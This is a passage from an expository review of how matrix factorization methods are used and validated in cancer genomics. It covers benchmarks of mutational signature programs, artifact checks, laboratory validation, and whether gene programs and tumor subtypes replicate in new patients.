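Both programs did well on the full set of genomes. Halving the number of tumors made SigProfiler less accurate and SignatureAnalyzer slightly more accurate. The team suspected that SignatureAnalyzer is more likely to split signatures when there are more tumors. In the team's other tests, most of the wrong signatures came from choosing the wrong rank.

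Lal and colleagues found a larger problem with SignatureAnalyzer when they compared programs on 50 artificial data sets, each with 116 patients and four true signatures. SignatureAnalyzer reconstructed the counts with the lowest error, so an analyst judging by fit would have chosen it, but its results were the furthest from the truth. It consistently reported too many signatures, and those signatures were too sparse. SigProfiler was better at finding the right number, although its signatures were quite noisy.

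Zito and Miller (2024), in *Compressive Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization for mutational signatures analysis*, also found that when their simulated data departed from the assumed model, SignatureAnalyzer recovered the signatures poorly despite having one of the two lowest reconstruction errors.

Lal and colleagues proposed their own program, SparseSignatures, as a remedy. It penalizes nonzero entries in the signatures but not in the activities. To choose the rank and the strength of the penalty, it hides some entries of the table and finds the settings that predict them best. This is a more demanding test than measuring fit, because a signature that only describes noise should not help predict hidden counts. But the program also starts with a fixed background signature, derived from SBS5 or from mutations that parents pass to their children. SparseSignatures performed worse on every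 measure without this signature, which is the hardest to infer, so much of its advantage came from having it supplied in advance.

Wu and colleagues studied a much simpler problem in more detail. They made 20 data sets of 500 tumors, each containing only SBS1 and SBS5, and varied the relative size of the two signatures and the correlation between their activities. They tested 18 methods, most of them with 20 random starts per data set. When the methods had to choose the rank, four usually recovered both signatures. SignatureAnalyzer often found SBS1 correctly but split SBS5, moving some of its peaks into an extra, extremely sparse signature. Its main difficulty was choosing the rank, since it recovered both signatures accurately when the rank was fixed at two.

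Several methods given the correct rank still returned a blend of SBS1 and SBS5 in place of SBS5 when SBS1 caused at least twice as many mutations. Five programs gave different results although they all called the same NMF code. Two of them ran it from a single random start while others used 200, and one added a tiny number to every count for no stated reason. Two programs always used 123,456 as their random seed, which gave the fourth-worst result of the 21 seeds tested.

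An earlier comparison, *Computational tools to detect signatures of mutational processes in DNA from tumours* (Omichessan, Severi and Perduca, 2019), gave each program the true number of signatures, or rank, so it could not have exposed problems with choosing that number.

### Who ran the comparisons

Most of these comparisons were run by researchers who had developed one of the programs, and their own program usually ranked first. Lal and colleagues ranked SparseSignatures first, and Jin and colleagues MuSiCal. Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor*, tested a newer version of SigProfiler on more than 60,000 artificial genomes. To avoid bias, they drew the true signatures from three sources, including SignatureAnalyzer's results and random patterns. Their program came first, but Wu and colleagues report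 that its developers had optimized it on the same test data.

Two of the researchers who compared the 18 methods had also worked on SigProfilerExtractor. But they did not tune any method to the new data, and a program called hdp had the highest average score.

The same program can appear to have opposite faults on different test data. In the study by Islam and colleagues, a program called sigfit found on average only about a third of the true number of signatures. In the test with SBS1 and SBS5, it returned several almost identical copies of each. The overall rankings are therefore weak evidence of how the programs would perform on a new set of tumors. The finding that SignatureAnalyzer splits signatures too readily is better supported, because several groups reached it with different data and the program's developers had noticed a milder form of the problem.

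### The case for the 2020 catalog

The main argument for the catalog is that it agrees with the previous one. All but one of the 30 earlier signatures reappeared, and the exception came from a type of sample missing from the new data. Excluding signatures that had split, the median cosine similarity between old and new versions was 0.95. The new collection contained about ten times as many mutations as any earlier study, so the agreement held even with much more data.

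This is good evidence that the signatures are stable but weaker evidence that they are correct. An earlier version of SigProfiler produced the old catalog, so a bias in the method could persist in the new one. The median is also a poor guide to the hardest cases, because it leaves out the split signatures and up to half of the rest could fall below it.

Alexandrov and colleagues also point out that the new signatures are easier to tell apart. The median cosine similarity between different signatures fell from 0.238 to 0.098, and that between SBS5 and SBS16 fell from 0.90 to 0.65. Clearer separation helps researchers assign signatures to tumors, but either removing the effects of bleeding or making every signature too sparse would produce it.

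Agreement between the two programs is more informative, because they choose the rank in different ways and worked from different tables. They agreed most on signatures with distinctive peaks. The team did not average the two sets of results because it had no reason to think an average would be closer to the truth. It used SigProfiler's signatures in the main account, for brevity and continuity with the earlier catalog, and published SignatureAnalyzer's alongside them. Laboratory experiments provide more independent evidence for some signatures.

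### Newer programs and the same disagreement

Later work has traced part of the disagreement to the statistical model. Many programs assume that mutation counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Real counts usually vary more than this, and a program may add signatures to fit the excess variation. In *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, Xue, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated three departures from the model. They replaced 2% of the mutations with random contamination, altered the signatures slightly from tumor to tumor, or doubled the variance of the counts. Under these conditions, SigProfilerExtractor tended to miss signatures, especially weak ones. Xue and colleagues suggest this is because it keeps only signatures that recur across resampled data. SignatureAnalyzer reported many signatures, but often with the wrong shape.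 Even when the model was exactly right, its estimate of the strongest signature in simulated lung cancers had a cosine error of 0.20, while the other three programs had errors below 0.01.

Their own program, BayesPowerNMF, weakens the influence of the data on purpose:

posterior ∝ (likelihood)^ξ × prior, with ξ between 0 and 1

At ξ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference. A smaller ξ makes the program less likely to add a signature to account for a small misfit. To choose ξ, the program simulates tumors with the same three kinds of departure and picks a value that recovers the known signatures. In simulated liver cancers with 21 true signatures, BayesPowerNMF found nine on average from 30 tumors, while SigProfilerExtractor needed 230 tumors to find as many. But Xue and colleagues tuned and tested their program on the same kinds of simulated error, which gave it an advantage.

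BayesPowerNMF's results on real tumors are harder to judge. It found more signatures than SigProfilerExtractor in four of six cancer types. In liver cancer it found 25, compared with SigProfilerExtractor's 14, but the closest matches for nine of the 25 were signatures that the 2020 catalog does not associate with liver cancer. These nine could be discoveries or errors, and comparing them with the catalog is a weak test because researchers used SigProfiler to help create it. BayesPowerNMF is also too slow for very large collections.

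Other researchers still encounter this disagreement. In *Sex and smoking bias in the selection of somatic mutations* (2025), a study of human bladder tissue, hdp extracted five signatures and SigProfilerExtractor extracted three from the same input. The three resembled the most active of the five, so the programs' results differed only in the less active signatures.

Another recent approach analyzes several studies together and estimates which signatures they share. In the simulations in *Bayesian multi-study non-negative matrix factorization for mutational signatures* (2025), it detected more true signatures than standard programs run on each study separately, and produced fewer false ones than standard programs run on a single pooled table. One version of the method starts from the known catalog and also looks for new signatures. Its developers tested it on data sets that each contained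 only one signature, a slightly altered copy of one in the catalog. In most runs, the program wrongly reported two signatures, one known and one new.

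## How were real mutational processes told apart from artifacts?

DNA sequencing errors also follow patterns, and factorization extracts these as readily as biological ones, so better programs cannot remove every false signature. Alexandrov and colleagues extracted 67 single-base signatures from all their collections of tumors for the 2020 catalog. They judged 49 likely to be biological and labeled the other 18 possible artifacts. They had no formula for this, but they published a list of reasons for believing a signature is real. Each reason rules out some errors but misses others.

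### The artifact checklist

The first check is to inspect the raw data. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, called reads, which software aligns to a reference genome. A false mutation often leaves traces in the reads. It may appear in only a tiny share of those covering its position, or sit beside an insertion or deletion in repetitive DNA. Inspecting the reads can expose misread or misaligned letters, but it cannot show that the mutations in a signature come from a single process. A signature that merges two processes consists entirely of genuine mutations, and so does each half of a signature that a program has wrongly split.

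A signature found at only one sequencing center suggests a laboratory fault, although the center may have studied unusual patients. A signature found in only one kind of data can also be real. SBS42 appeared only in exomes, yet researchers attribute it to haloalkanes, a group of industrial chemicals. Finding a signature in many data sets doesn't rule out an artifact either. Alexandrov and colleagues wrote that such a signature is "either a common sequencing artefact or something real".

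When a cell reads a gene, it repairs some kinds of damage better on the strand it is reading, so more mutations end up on the other strand. Sequencing errors are unlikely to show this strand bias, so it is good evidence that the mutations arose in living cells. However, a signature that blends two real ones could show it too.

In some tumors, one signature accounts for most of the mutations. These nearly pure samples limit how far a pattern can shift in the cone picture, and they make it unlikely that the program assembled the signature from unrelated pieces. They don't rule out laboratory damage, which could also account for most of the apparent mutations in a badly preserved sample.

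A correlation with a known exposure, such as SBS4's with smoking, links a signature to something outside the laboratory. But smokers may differ from nonsmokers in other ways, and tobacco smoke contains many mutagens, so the correlation alone doesn't identify the cause. Correlation with age is even less specific, and it can't help separate SBS1 from SBS5 because both show it.

Even when a signature replicates, what it represents can remain unclear. In *A practical framework and online tool for mutational signature analyses*, Degasperi, Amarante and colleagues (2020) extracted signatures organ by organ from 3,107 primary cancers and then from 3,096 metastatic ones. In 14 of the 15 organs they compared, the new signatures most resembled those from the same organ in the first collection. This may be because the same process leaves a slightly different pattern in each organ, or because factorization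 merges the same two processes each time, as it did with SBS2 and SBS13 in cervical cancers despite plentiful mutations.

### Producing the mutations on purpose

An experiment avoids much of this ambiguity because the researchers know what they did to the cells. Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, exposed human stem cells to 79 agents, most of them known or suspected carcinogens. They usually chose a dose that reduced cell viability by 40–60%. They then grew colonies from single surviving cells, so every cell in a colony carried its founder's mutations, and sequenced the genomes of 324 colonies.

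Kucab and colleagues didn't need factorization because they could compare colonies treated with a known agent to untreated ones. Each untreated colony had acquired about 245 substitutions in culture. They subtracted this background pattern from the treated colonies and accepted what remained only if the treatment had added enough mutations and the result was consistent between colonies. Forty-one agents left a substitution signature.

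Some of these signatures closely matched the ones that factorization had extracted from tumors. For aristolochic acid, a plant toxin, the cosine similarity was 0.99. It was 0.94 between the signature of simulated sunlight and the ultraviolet signature from tumors, and 0.84 to 0.95 between the signatures of several chemicals in tobacco smoke and the lung cancer signature. This agreement between two very different methods is strong evidence that the matching signatures are real.

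The experiment also showed that unrelated chemicals can produce similar patterns. Dibenzo[a,l]pyrene and its active form produced patterns with cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.96 to the signatures of aristolochic acid in liver and kidney cancers. Kucab and colleagues think that dibenzo[a,l]pyrene and aristolochic acid damage the same DNA base, and that the patients had not been exposed to dibenzo[a,l]pyrene. Even when an experiment proves that a chemical can produce a pattern, other evidence is needed to show that it did so in a particular tumor.

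Negative results need similar care. Acetaldehyde triggered the stem cells' DNA damage response but left no detectable signature. Simulated sunlight produced no strand bias, probably because the exposure lasted only about eight seconds. The chemotherapy drug temozolomide produced a signature unlike the one previously associated with it in brain tumors. The earlier association could be wrong, or stem cells may repair the damage differently from tumor cells.

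In *A systematic CRISPR screen defines mutational mechanisms underpinning signatures*, Zou, Koh and colleagues (2021) disabled the cells' repair genes instead of adding a mutagen. A data release with the same title (Nik-Zainal, 2022) describes knockouts of 43 genes and 173 sequenced colonies. Nine knockouts produced marked signatures. Because the cells received no extra damage, the experiment could have missed genes that matter only after an exposure such as sunlight.

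The knockouts also help test whether a split between two signatures is real. Degasperi and colleagues had obtained two signatures for defects in mismatch repair, which corrects DNA copying errors, but warned that the second might not be separate. Zou and colleagues found that disabling MLH1, MSH2 or MSH6 gave similar patterns, while disabling PMS2, also a mismatch repair gene, gave a distinct one. Defective mismatch repair can therefore produce more than one real signature, though this doesn't settle how best to divide the tumor data.

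Bacteria can also cause mutations. In 2020, Pleguezuelos-Manzano and colleagues exposed organoids, miniature tissues grown in the laboratory, to gut bacteria that make colibactin, a toxin that damages DNA. Chen, Ramazzotti and colleagues (2023) report in *Contribution of pks+ E. coli mutations to colorectal carcinogenesis* that colibactin leaves the substitution signature SBS88 and short deletions in runs of the letter T.

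Chen and colleagues looked for these marks in 30 patients with colorectal cancer. They had missed SBS88 when they first analyzed the cancers and again when they repeated that analysis. They detected it when they added normal tissue, where fewer other mutations obscure it. They then found it in the cancers of 23 of the 30 patients and in distant normal tissue from five of ten, compared with 12 of 40 people without cancer. The people without cancer came from an earlier study, so differences in sampling could explain part of the gap.

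Including SBS88 improved the fit to the cancers, but adding a signature nearly always improves the fit. Better evidence came from data the factorization had not used. Sequencing reads from 19 of the 30 patients contained the bacterial genes for making colibactin, and samples with those genes had more of the short deletions. SBS88 itself did not differ clearly between samples with and without the genes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to dilution by other signatures. They also note that the mutations record past exposure, while the reads show only which bacteria were present at sampling.

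### A false alarm in multiple myeloma

SBS3 is a flat signature that appears in tumors without working copies of BRCA1 or BRCA2. Cells need these genes for homologous recombination, an accurate way of repairing broken DNA. Drugs called PARP inhibitors block another part of DNA repair and can kill cells that lack homologous recombination, so finding SBS3 in a tumor can suggest a treatment.

In *Multiple mechanisms can disrupt oncogenic pathways in multiple myeloma*, Hoang and Houlston (2018) summarized an analysis of 765 genomes from this cancer of antibody-producing blood cells. The analysis found SBS3 in more than 30% of tumors, and they interpreted the signature as a sign of defective homologous recombination. The analysis used attribution, in which a program fitted the 30 signatures then in the catalog to each tumor.

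In *A practical guide for mutational signature analysis in hematological malignancies*, Maura, Degasperi and colleagues (2019) tried the same approach on 30 other myeloma genomes. It returned SBS3, but also the tobacco signature and a liver-specific one, neither of which makes sense in myeloma. When they instead extracted signatures from the data with NMF, they found five, none of which was SBS3. One was new, so fitting to the catalog could not have found it.

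NMF's failure to find SBS3 in 30 tumors is weak evidence that the signature was absent, since NMF often misses faint signatures in small collections. Maura and colleagues therefore ran two further checks. First, they fitted the tumors with and without SBS3. Including it reduced the error by a statistically significant but very small amount, and when it was left out, the program assigned most of its mutations to SBS5 and SBS8, which also have flat profiles. Second, they replaced SBS5 or SBS8 with SBS3, and either change made the fit clearly worse, so they concluded that SBS5 and SBS8 were needed to explain the mutations and SBS3 was not.

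The second check was for other damage that defective homologous recombination leaves behind, including deletions with short matching sequences at their ends and certain rearrangements. The HRDetect classifier combines these marks with SBS3 and SBS8. With SBS3 left out, it classified none of the 30 tumors as deficient. With SBS3 included, one tumor had a high score, but it lacked the characteristic deletions and rearrangements. Maura and colleagues concluded that SBS3 was probably a false positive. HRDetect had been trained on solid tumors, and 30 patients can't rule out the defect in a minority of myelomas, but the only evidence for it in this group was the fitted SBS3 signature.

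The group that had reported SBS3 partly accepted the criticism. Hoang, Cornish and colleagues (2019), in *Mutational processes contributing to the development of multiple myeloma*, combined signatures 3, 5 and 8 into one category because programs can fail to distinguish them. They still argued that finding these profiles in a large series of patients supports a role for defective DNA repair. This argument is unconvincing because SBS5 also occurs in normal tissue, so a category that includes it can't establish a repair defect. The sample of 850 genomes doesn't resolve the ambiguity, which comes from the method.

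SBS3 can occur without the other marks of defective homologous recombination, even in cells grown in the laboratory. *Characterizing Mutational Signatures in Human Cancer Cell Lines Reveals Episodic APOBEC Mutagenesis* describes a breast cancer line without working BRCA1 that kept producing SBS3 along with the expected deletions and rearrangements. Four other lines produced SBS3 without many deletions or rearrangements, and two of them had no obvious BRCA defect. Degasperi and colleagues found that identifying defective homologous recombination from a substitution signature alone gives many false positives, and they recommend combining several kinds of mutation.

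### Why programs assign too many signatures

The myeloma error is an example of over-assignment. Mutation counts vary by chance, so a class with an expected count of 25 will often contain 20 or 30. A program that minimizes fitting error will use any signature in the catalog that can absorb part of a chance surplus, and it will use more signatures when it has more to choose from.

Jin and colleagues simulated a tumor from seven signatures and fitted it with the full catalog by nonnegative least squares, which finds the nonnegative activities with the smallest squared error. The fit assigned activity to 18 signatures that were not in the simulated tumor. The usual remedy is to delete any signature that accounts for less than a fixed share of the mutations, but no cutoff recovered exactly the original seven. A few dozen mutations can be enough to establish a signature with one or two sharp peaks,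 but a flat signature may remain doubtful even with many more.

Their program, MuSiCal, calculates how much less probable the observed counts become when it removes a signature, and keeps the signature only if the drop exceeds a threshold. In the simulated tumor, this gave the correct seven signatures when the threshold was in the right range. If the threshold was too low, false signatures returned, and if it was too high, only the strongest true ones remained. MuSiCal chooses the threshold by simulating new tumors from its own answer and checking whether the signatures extracted from them resemble those extracted from the real data. This tests whether the answer is consistent with the data, but a wrong answer could be consistent too.

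Restricting the catalog also helps, and Maura and colleagues recommend fitting only the signatures that an extraction has already found. But extraction can also assign a real signature to the wrong patients. When they ran NMF on 50 untreated leukemias together with two that had developed after platinum chemotherapy, it assigned the platinum signature to untreated patients too. When they removed the two treated cases, the signature disappeared from the untreated patients.

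### SBS_D, a signature that researchers had explained away

Caution about extra signatures can also lead researchers to dismiss a real one. An earlier study of 802 colorectal cancers with working DNA repair had extracted 16 signatures. Researchers generally treat an extracted signature as new only if no mixture of catalog signatures reproduces it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. One signature, SBS_D, reached exactly 0.90 with a mixture of SBS1, SBS5, SBS18 and SBS34. No other large study had reported a similar signature, so the team listed it as a mixture but acknowledged that it might be new. SBS_D was active in 428 of the tumors and accounted for 8.5% of all the mutations.

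Members of that team re-examined the result in *Identification and validation of a previously missed mutational signature in colorectal cancer* (Kazachkova, Otlu and colleagues, 2026). They noticed that the same extraction had already produced a near-perfect copy of SBS18, which researchers link to damage by reactive oxygen, and compared this copy with SBS_D.

| | Copy of SBS18 | SBS_D |
|---|---|---|
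| Cosine with SBS18 (C-to-A changes only) | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| When active | Early, or both early and late | Mostly late |
| Near nucleosomes | More mutations, at regular intervals | Fewer mutations, no regular spacing |
| Strand bias and replication timing | Similar to SBS_D | Similar to the copy |

Strand bias, one of the better items on the 2020 checklist, could not separate the two signatures, but evidence from mutation timing and nucleosomes (the protein spools around which DNA winds) did. Duplicated stretches of chromosome show the timing, because a mutation that occurred before the duplication is present on more than one copy, while a later one is on a single copy.

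Other studies could have missed SBS_D by pooling tumors that have defective repair with those that don't. When Kazachkova and colleagues analyzed all 981 tumors in the collection together, they found 27 signatures, none of which had a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more with SBS_D. Repair-deficient tumors have about ten times as many mutations as the others, and their signatures partly resemble SBS_D and can mask it.

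The team then extracted signatures from repair-proficient tumors in three other collections: 390 mainly from the United States, 694 from Sweden and 1,532 from the United Kingdom. SBS_D appeared in all three. The team used the same extraction program on these 2,616 cancers, which could have repeated an error, but two other programs had also detected SBS_D in the original data. Mutations in the collections had also been identified with different software, which makes a processing artifact less likely.

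The cosine rule, however, doesn't support calling SBS_D new. The original mixture excluded signatures of defective repair because the tumors showed no such defects. With the whole catalog available, a mixture reproduced SBS_D with a cosine of 0.98, which passes the usual cutoff for calling it a mixture. The largest part, 44%, was SBS10c, which comes from mutations in POLD1, a gene for an enzyme that copies DNA and corrects its own errors. Another 12% was SBS15, which comes from defective mismatch repair. The case for a separate signature therefore depends on showing that the tumors did not have these defects.

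There is good evidence that defects in POLD1 or mismatch repair did not cause SBS_D. Kazachkova and colleagues found no harmful POLD1 mutations in the 802 tumors, and the only tumor with a harmful mutation in a mismatch repair gene had no SBS_D. Tumors with either defect usually have 10 to 100 times as many mutations and fairly stable chromosomes, whereas most tumors with SBS_D had many chromosomal changes.

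The cause of SBS_D is unknown. In all four collections, tumors with the signature had 1.3 to 1.4 times as many small insertions and deletions as those without it. Like SBS10c, SBS_D is depleted at nucleosomes. Kazachkova and colleagues suggest that POLD1's error correction, and perhaps mismatch repair, becomes slightly less reliable late in a tumor's development without any detectable mutation in the genes. They have not tested this in cells. The signature is provisionally named SBS111, and they accept that analyzing larger collections may split it into smaller components.

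## Did gene programs and tumor subtypes found by factorization hold up in new patients?

SBS_D became more credible when it reappeared in three further collections of tumors. Researchers can test factors from gene expression data the same way. Each entry in the data table measures how much RNA a tumor's cells made from one gene, and biologists call the factors gene programs or metagenes. Many laboratories have measured the same types of cancer, so researchers have plenty of data to check whether a program found in one group of patients reappears in another.

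### Matching programs across datasets

Cantini, Kairov and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes*, compared PCA, NMF and ICA on 14 colorectal, eight breast and four ovarian cancer datasets. They factorized each dataset separately and correlated its programs with those from every other dataset of the same cancer. They linked two programs if each was the other's best match. Programs that reflect a common biological process should form a tight cluster with one member from each dataset.

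A version of ICA that combines many runs and favors stable components did best. In colorectal cancer, 65 of its programs (6.7%) had no match in any other dataset, compared with 129 for NMF and 173 for PCA. It also produced about 2,900 links between datasets, roughly 1,000 more than the other methods.

These counts are useful for comparing methods but can't prove replication, because the matching rule has no minimum correlation. Suppose two datasets each yield 100 unrelated programs, and the 10,000 correlations between them are independent random numbers. Two programs are mutual best matches if their correlation is the largest of the 199 correlations involving either program, so each pair has a 1/199 chance of matching. About 10,000/199, or 50, pairs would therefore match by chance. With 13 other datasets to search, almost every random program would have a match in at least one of them. Tight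 clustering is better evidence of replication, because if program A matches B and B matches C, A would rarely also match C by chance. Stabilized ICA had the most tightly clustered matches.

All four ovarian datasets contained the same 418 tumors, measured with different technologies, so any differences came from the measurement or the factorization. Even so, the matched programs from stabilized ICA had an average correlation of only about 0.4.

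Cantini and colleagues give several reasons for the ranking. Making the gene patterns independent worked much better than making the activities independent. PCA tended to combine several processes in one component, and its later components often failed to replicate. NMF can't use negative numbers, so each gene's average activity wasn't subtracted first, and all of NMF's programs were biased toward that average. The researchers removed this bias before matching.

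The comparison favored ICA in one respect, because Cantini and colleagues stabilized ICA with a protocol they had developed but knew of no validated way to stabilize NMF on this kind of data. In a separate test, they chose the rank specifically for NMF, and the methods still placed in the same order.

They also checked the programs against known facts about the patients. In one large colorectal dataset, the patient's sex, the tumor's rate of cell division, and the amount of connective tissue in the tumor were each strongly associated with a single stabilized ICA program. The first PCA component reflected both cell division and connective tissue. But another group of replicated programs followed the genes' GC content (the share of their DNA letters that are G or C), which the researchers classed as a technical effect.

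### Choosing the number of programs

Kairov, Cantini and colleagues examined how the number of components affects ICA in *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* (2017). They extracted between 2 and 100 components from 37 cancer datasets, repeating each analysis 100 times from random starts. Nearly all the components were stable when they extracted only a few, but many were unstable when they extracted more. They recommended the number at which unstable components begin to accumulate, which was usually between 15 and 30 for the larger datasets.

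In six breast cancer datasets, the components that were most stable within one dataset were the most likely to replicate in the others. Two common ranking criteria, the variance a component explains and how far it departs from a Gaussian distribution, did not predict replication well. Stability is therefore useful for choosing which programs to test in new patients.

Extracting too many components did less harm than extracting too few. When Kairov and colleagues raised the rank to 100, 90% of the components found at the recommended rank still had a mutual best match among the 100. About 15% also resembled a second component, which suggests that they had split. One of these was the immune factor that separates into different immune cell types. The additional components were often driven by a single gene, but some of those replicated too and involved genes with known roles in breast cancer.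 Too low a rank could miss real programs. In the largest breast cancer dataset, the recommended rank was 29, but a known inflammation program appeared reliably only above rank 38.

### A positive case in bacteria

Bacteria offer a better test of whether researchers have interpreted replicated programs correctly. Biologists have spent decades working out which proteins switch which genes on and off in *Escherichia coli*, so they can compare each program with the genes a known regulator controls.

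Sastry, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Independent component analysis recovers consistent regulatory signals from disparate datasets*, applied ICA separately to five *E. coli* datasets. Different groups had produced the datasets over 15 years, with different technologies and under very different growth conditions. Sastry and colleagues matched components between datasets by the same rule as Cantini and colleagues, but discarded links with a correlation below 0.3, which removes most chance matches. Of the 336 components ICA found, 151 (45%) had a match in another dataset, and 110 of those corresponded to the targets of a known regulator.

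One component appeared in all five datasets and corresponded to CysB, a protein that controls the use of sulfur. On average, each version shared 87% of its genes with the others. The version from the smallest dataset (56 samples) also contained many genes for making other amino acids. A weighted sum of ten components from the largest dataset partly reproduced this version, which suggests that the small dataset had too little variety to separate them.

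Components that reflected a gene deleted from or added to a laboratory strain almost never matched components from other datasets, because those datasets didn't contain the strain. Similarly, the component for a regulator that responds only to an unusual nutrient will be missing from experiments that never supply that nutrient. A missing match therefore counts against a program only if the new data include the conditions that should activate it.

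### How consensus clustering turns factors into subtypes

Cancer researchers often want to sort patients into groups as well as find gene programs. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, introduced a widely used way to group tumors with NMF. The analyst chooses a rank k, runs NMF from a random start and assigns each tumor to its most active factor, which divides the tumors into k groups. The analyst repeats this, typically 20 to 100 times, and records for each pair of tumors the share of runs that put them in the same group. These shares form the consensus matrix. If the grouping is stable, nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1.

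To compare ranks, Brunet and colleagues built a tree of the tumors from the consensus matrix and calculated the cophenetic correlation, which measures how well distances in the tree agree with those in the matrix. It equals 1 if every pair of tumors always clusters together or always clusters apart. They recommended choosing ranks at which the correlation begins to fall.

On 38 leukemia samples, the method separated the two main types of acute leukemia at rank 2, with two samples misplaced. At rank 3 it also separated the B-cell and T-cell forms of one type, with one or two errors. At rank 4 it divided the B-cell leukemias into two groups. The grouping was stable, but Brunet and colleagues called the biological meaning of the fourth class "unclear".

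The researchers also analyzed 34 childhood brain tumors called medulloblastomas, nine of which belonged to a subtype that pathologists can recognize under a microscope. At rank 5, seven of the nine fell into one group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had tried two versions of NMF on these tumors and chose the one that recovered an already known subtype.

Assigning each tumor to one factor also discards information. A tumor with two almost equally active programs goes into the same group as one dominated by a single program. If most tumors are mixtures, the programs may be real even though the tumors don't form distinct subtypes.

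### Convincing clusters in data that have none

Groups can be stable without being separate. If tumors are spread evenly over a square, a program set to find four clusters will tend to cut the square into the same four quarters each time, because the corners determine where the boundaries fall. The consensus matrix will then look convincing even though there are no clusters.

John, Watson and colleagues (2020) showed the problem in *M3C*, using simulated data that formed a single cluster. In standard consensus clustering, which usually reruns a clustering program on random subsets of the samples, stability kept improving as the number of clusters rose, so the method favored ten, the largest number tested. The NMF version, judged by its cophenetic correlation, had the opposite bias and favored two, and neither method could return the correct answer of one.

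John and colleagues' remedy, M3C, simulates many datasets that each contain a single cluster but have the same correlations between genes as the real data. The correlations matter because genes that are regulated together stretch the cluster in some directions, and a clustering algorithm can split a stretched cluster at the same place every time. M3C then calculates how often the simulated data produce groups as stable as those found in the real data. They applied it to seven published datasets.

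| Dataset | Original number of subtypes | M3C's number |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 4 | 4 |
| Ovarian cancer | 4 | 5 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 2 |
| Breast cancer (microRNA) | 7 | 1 |
| Diffuse glioma | 4 | 8 |
| Lupus | 7 | 1 |
| Pheochromocytoma | 4 | 6 |

The breast cancer subtypes came from NMF and the lupus subtypes from another clustering method. In both cases M3C found no significant evidence of any clusters. This doesn't prove there are none, but the original claims of seven subtypes now need other support. The numbers in the remaining rows are less certain. In lung cancer, for instance, four clusters were also significant. M3C tests whether the data form a single Gaussian cloud, so a continuous but lopsided spread of patients could give a significant result without containing distinct groups. The same problem arises when researchers divide patients with depression into subtypes by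 their brain scans.

Researchers often try to confirm subtypes in new patients by selecting the genes that best distinguish the subtypes and showing that these genes form the same blocks in a second dataset. This method has a related flaw. Genes under common control rise and fall together in almost any set of patients, so the blocks can reappear even if the patients don't fall into distinct groups. Clustering the new patients from scratch and comparing the clusters with the original subtypes is more informative.

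### A pancreatic cancer subtype made of normal tissue

In 2011 Collisson and colleagues used consensus clustering with NMF to divide pancreatic cancers into three subtypes. They called one exocrine-like because its tumors had high activity in genes for digestive enzymes. Acinar cells in the healthy pancreas make these enzymes, so a tumor sample containing some normal tissue would also show high activity in these genes.

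*The limits of molecular signatures for pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma subtyping* (Lautizi, Baumbach and colleagues, 2022) reports that Collisson and colleagues recognized this possibility. They had found the other two subtypes, but not the exocrine-like one, in cancer cell lines, which contain no normal tissue. Their replication attempt was also ambiguous. The three subtypes returned when they clustered three other datasets together with their own, but clustering the new datasets individually gave different groups.

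In 2015, Moffitt and colleagues applied NMF to 357 samples that included primary tumors, metastases, cell lines and normal tissue from the pancreas and other organs. Including normal tissue let NMF assign normal-tissue genes to separate factors. The researchers then clustered the tumors using only the genes specific to tumor cells, and found two subtypes, classical and basal-like.

A year later Bailey and colleagues reported four subtypes in 96 pancreatic cancers. In one, "aberrantly differentiated endocrine exocrine" or ADEX, genes of the normal pancreas were also highly active. They had reason to think this was not contamination, because they had included only samples with more than 40% tumor cells and found the same four classes in a larger group of patients. But Lautizi and colleagues point out that Bailey's team had not checked the tumor content of the larger group. The original 96 also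 included some rare cancers of other types, such as acinar cell carcinomas, whose own cells may make digestive enzymes.

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American research project, tested all three classifications on 150 tumors in 2017. *Clinical Impact of Molecular Subtyping of Pancreatic Cancer*, a review, reports that low tumor content was associated with Collisson's exocrine-like and quasi-mesenchymal subtypes and with Bailey's ADEX and immunogenic subtypes, but not with either of Moffitt's two subtypes.

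In 2018 Puleo and colleagues explained why a little normal tissue can matter so much. In healthy acinar cells, 39 genes can account for half of all the RNA. If such cells supply 5% of a sample's RNA, these genes make up about 2.5% of the total, more than ten times their share if all of the roughly 20,000 human genes were equally active. A sample can easily contain that much acinar RNA and still meet a threshold of 40% tumor cells.

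Torre-Healy, Kawalerski and colleagues (2023), in *Open-source curation of a pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma gene expression analysis platform (pdacR)*, added a more direct test. ADEX activity correlated only weakly with tumor content in the TCGA tumors (−0.26), as expected, since a sample with few tumor cells may contain scar tissue or immune cells instead of normal pancreas. The comparison between tissues was clearer, with both the ADEX and the exocrine-like programs more active in normal pancreas than in pancreatic tumors, and absent in metastases and cell lines. The metastases are stronger evidence than the cell lines, because cancer cells can change in culture, while a metastasis grows in the patient, in an organ without pancreatic tissue. The paper favors the two-subtype model of Moffitt, who is one of its authors, but TCGA and Puleo's team reached similar conclusions about ADEX.

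Repeated discovery can't separate a real subtype from contamination by normal tissue, because surgeons everywhere remove these tumors from a pancreas. Supporters of the subtype can still point to how often studies have found it. *Genomic Heterogeneity of Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma and Its Clinical Impact* lists five names that different studies have used for it, and notes that some of these tumors resemble acinar cell carcinomas under the microscope. A few pancreatic cancers may well have such features. The gene program is real and replicates well, but most of the evidence suggests that it measures normal tissue and that researchers gave it the wrong name.

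The two remaining subtypes have held up better, although perhaps not as separate categories. When Puleo and colleagues restricted their analysis to the 78 samples with the most tumor cells, their five subtypes reduced to classical and basal-like. Another team found Moffitt's subtypes consistent across nine groups of patients. However, Lautizi and colleagues describe a single-cell study in which 13 of 15 tumors contained both classical and basal-like cells. A tumor's label may therefore depend on the proportions of the two.

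### How many subtypes of ovarian cancer are there?

By 2014, three research teams had each reported four subtypes of high-grade serous ovarian cancer, the most common and aggressive form of the disease. TCGA called them mesenchymal, proliferative, immunoreactive and differentiated. Two of the studies, including TCGA's, left out roughly 8–15% of the tumors.

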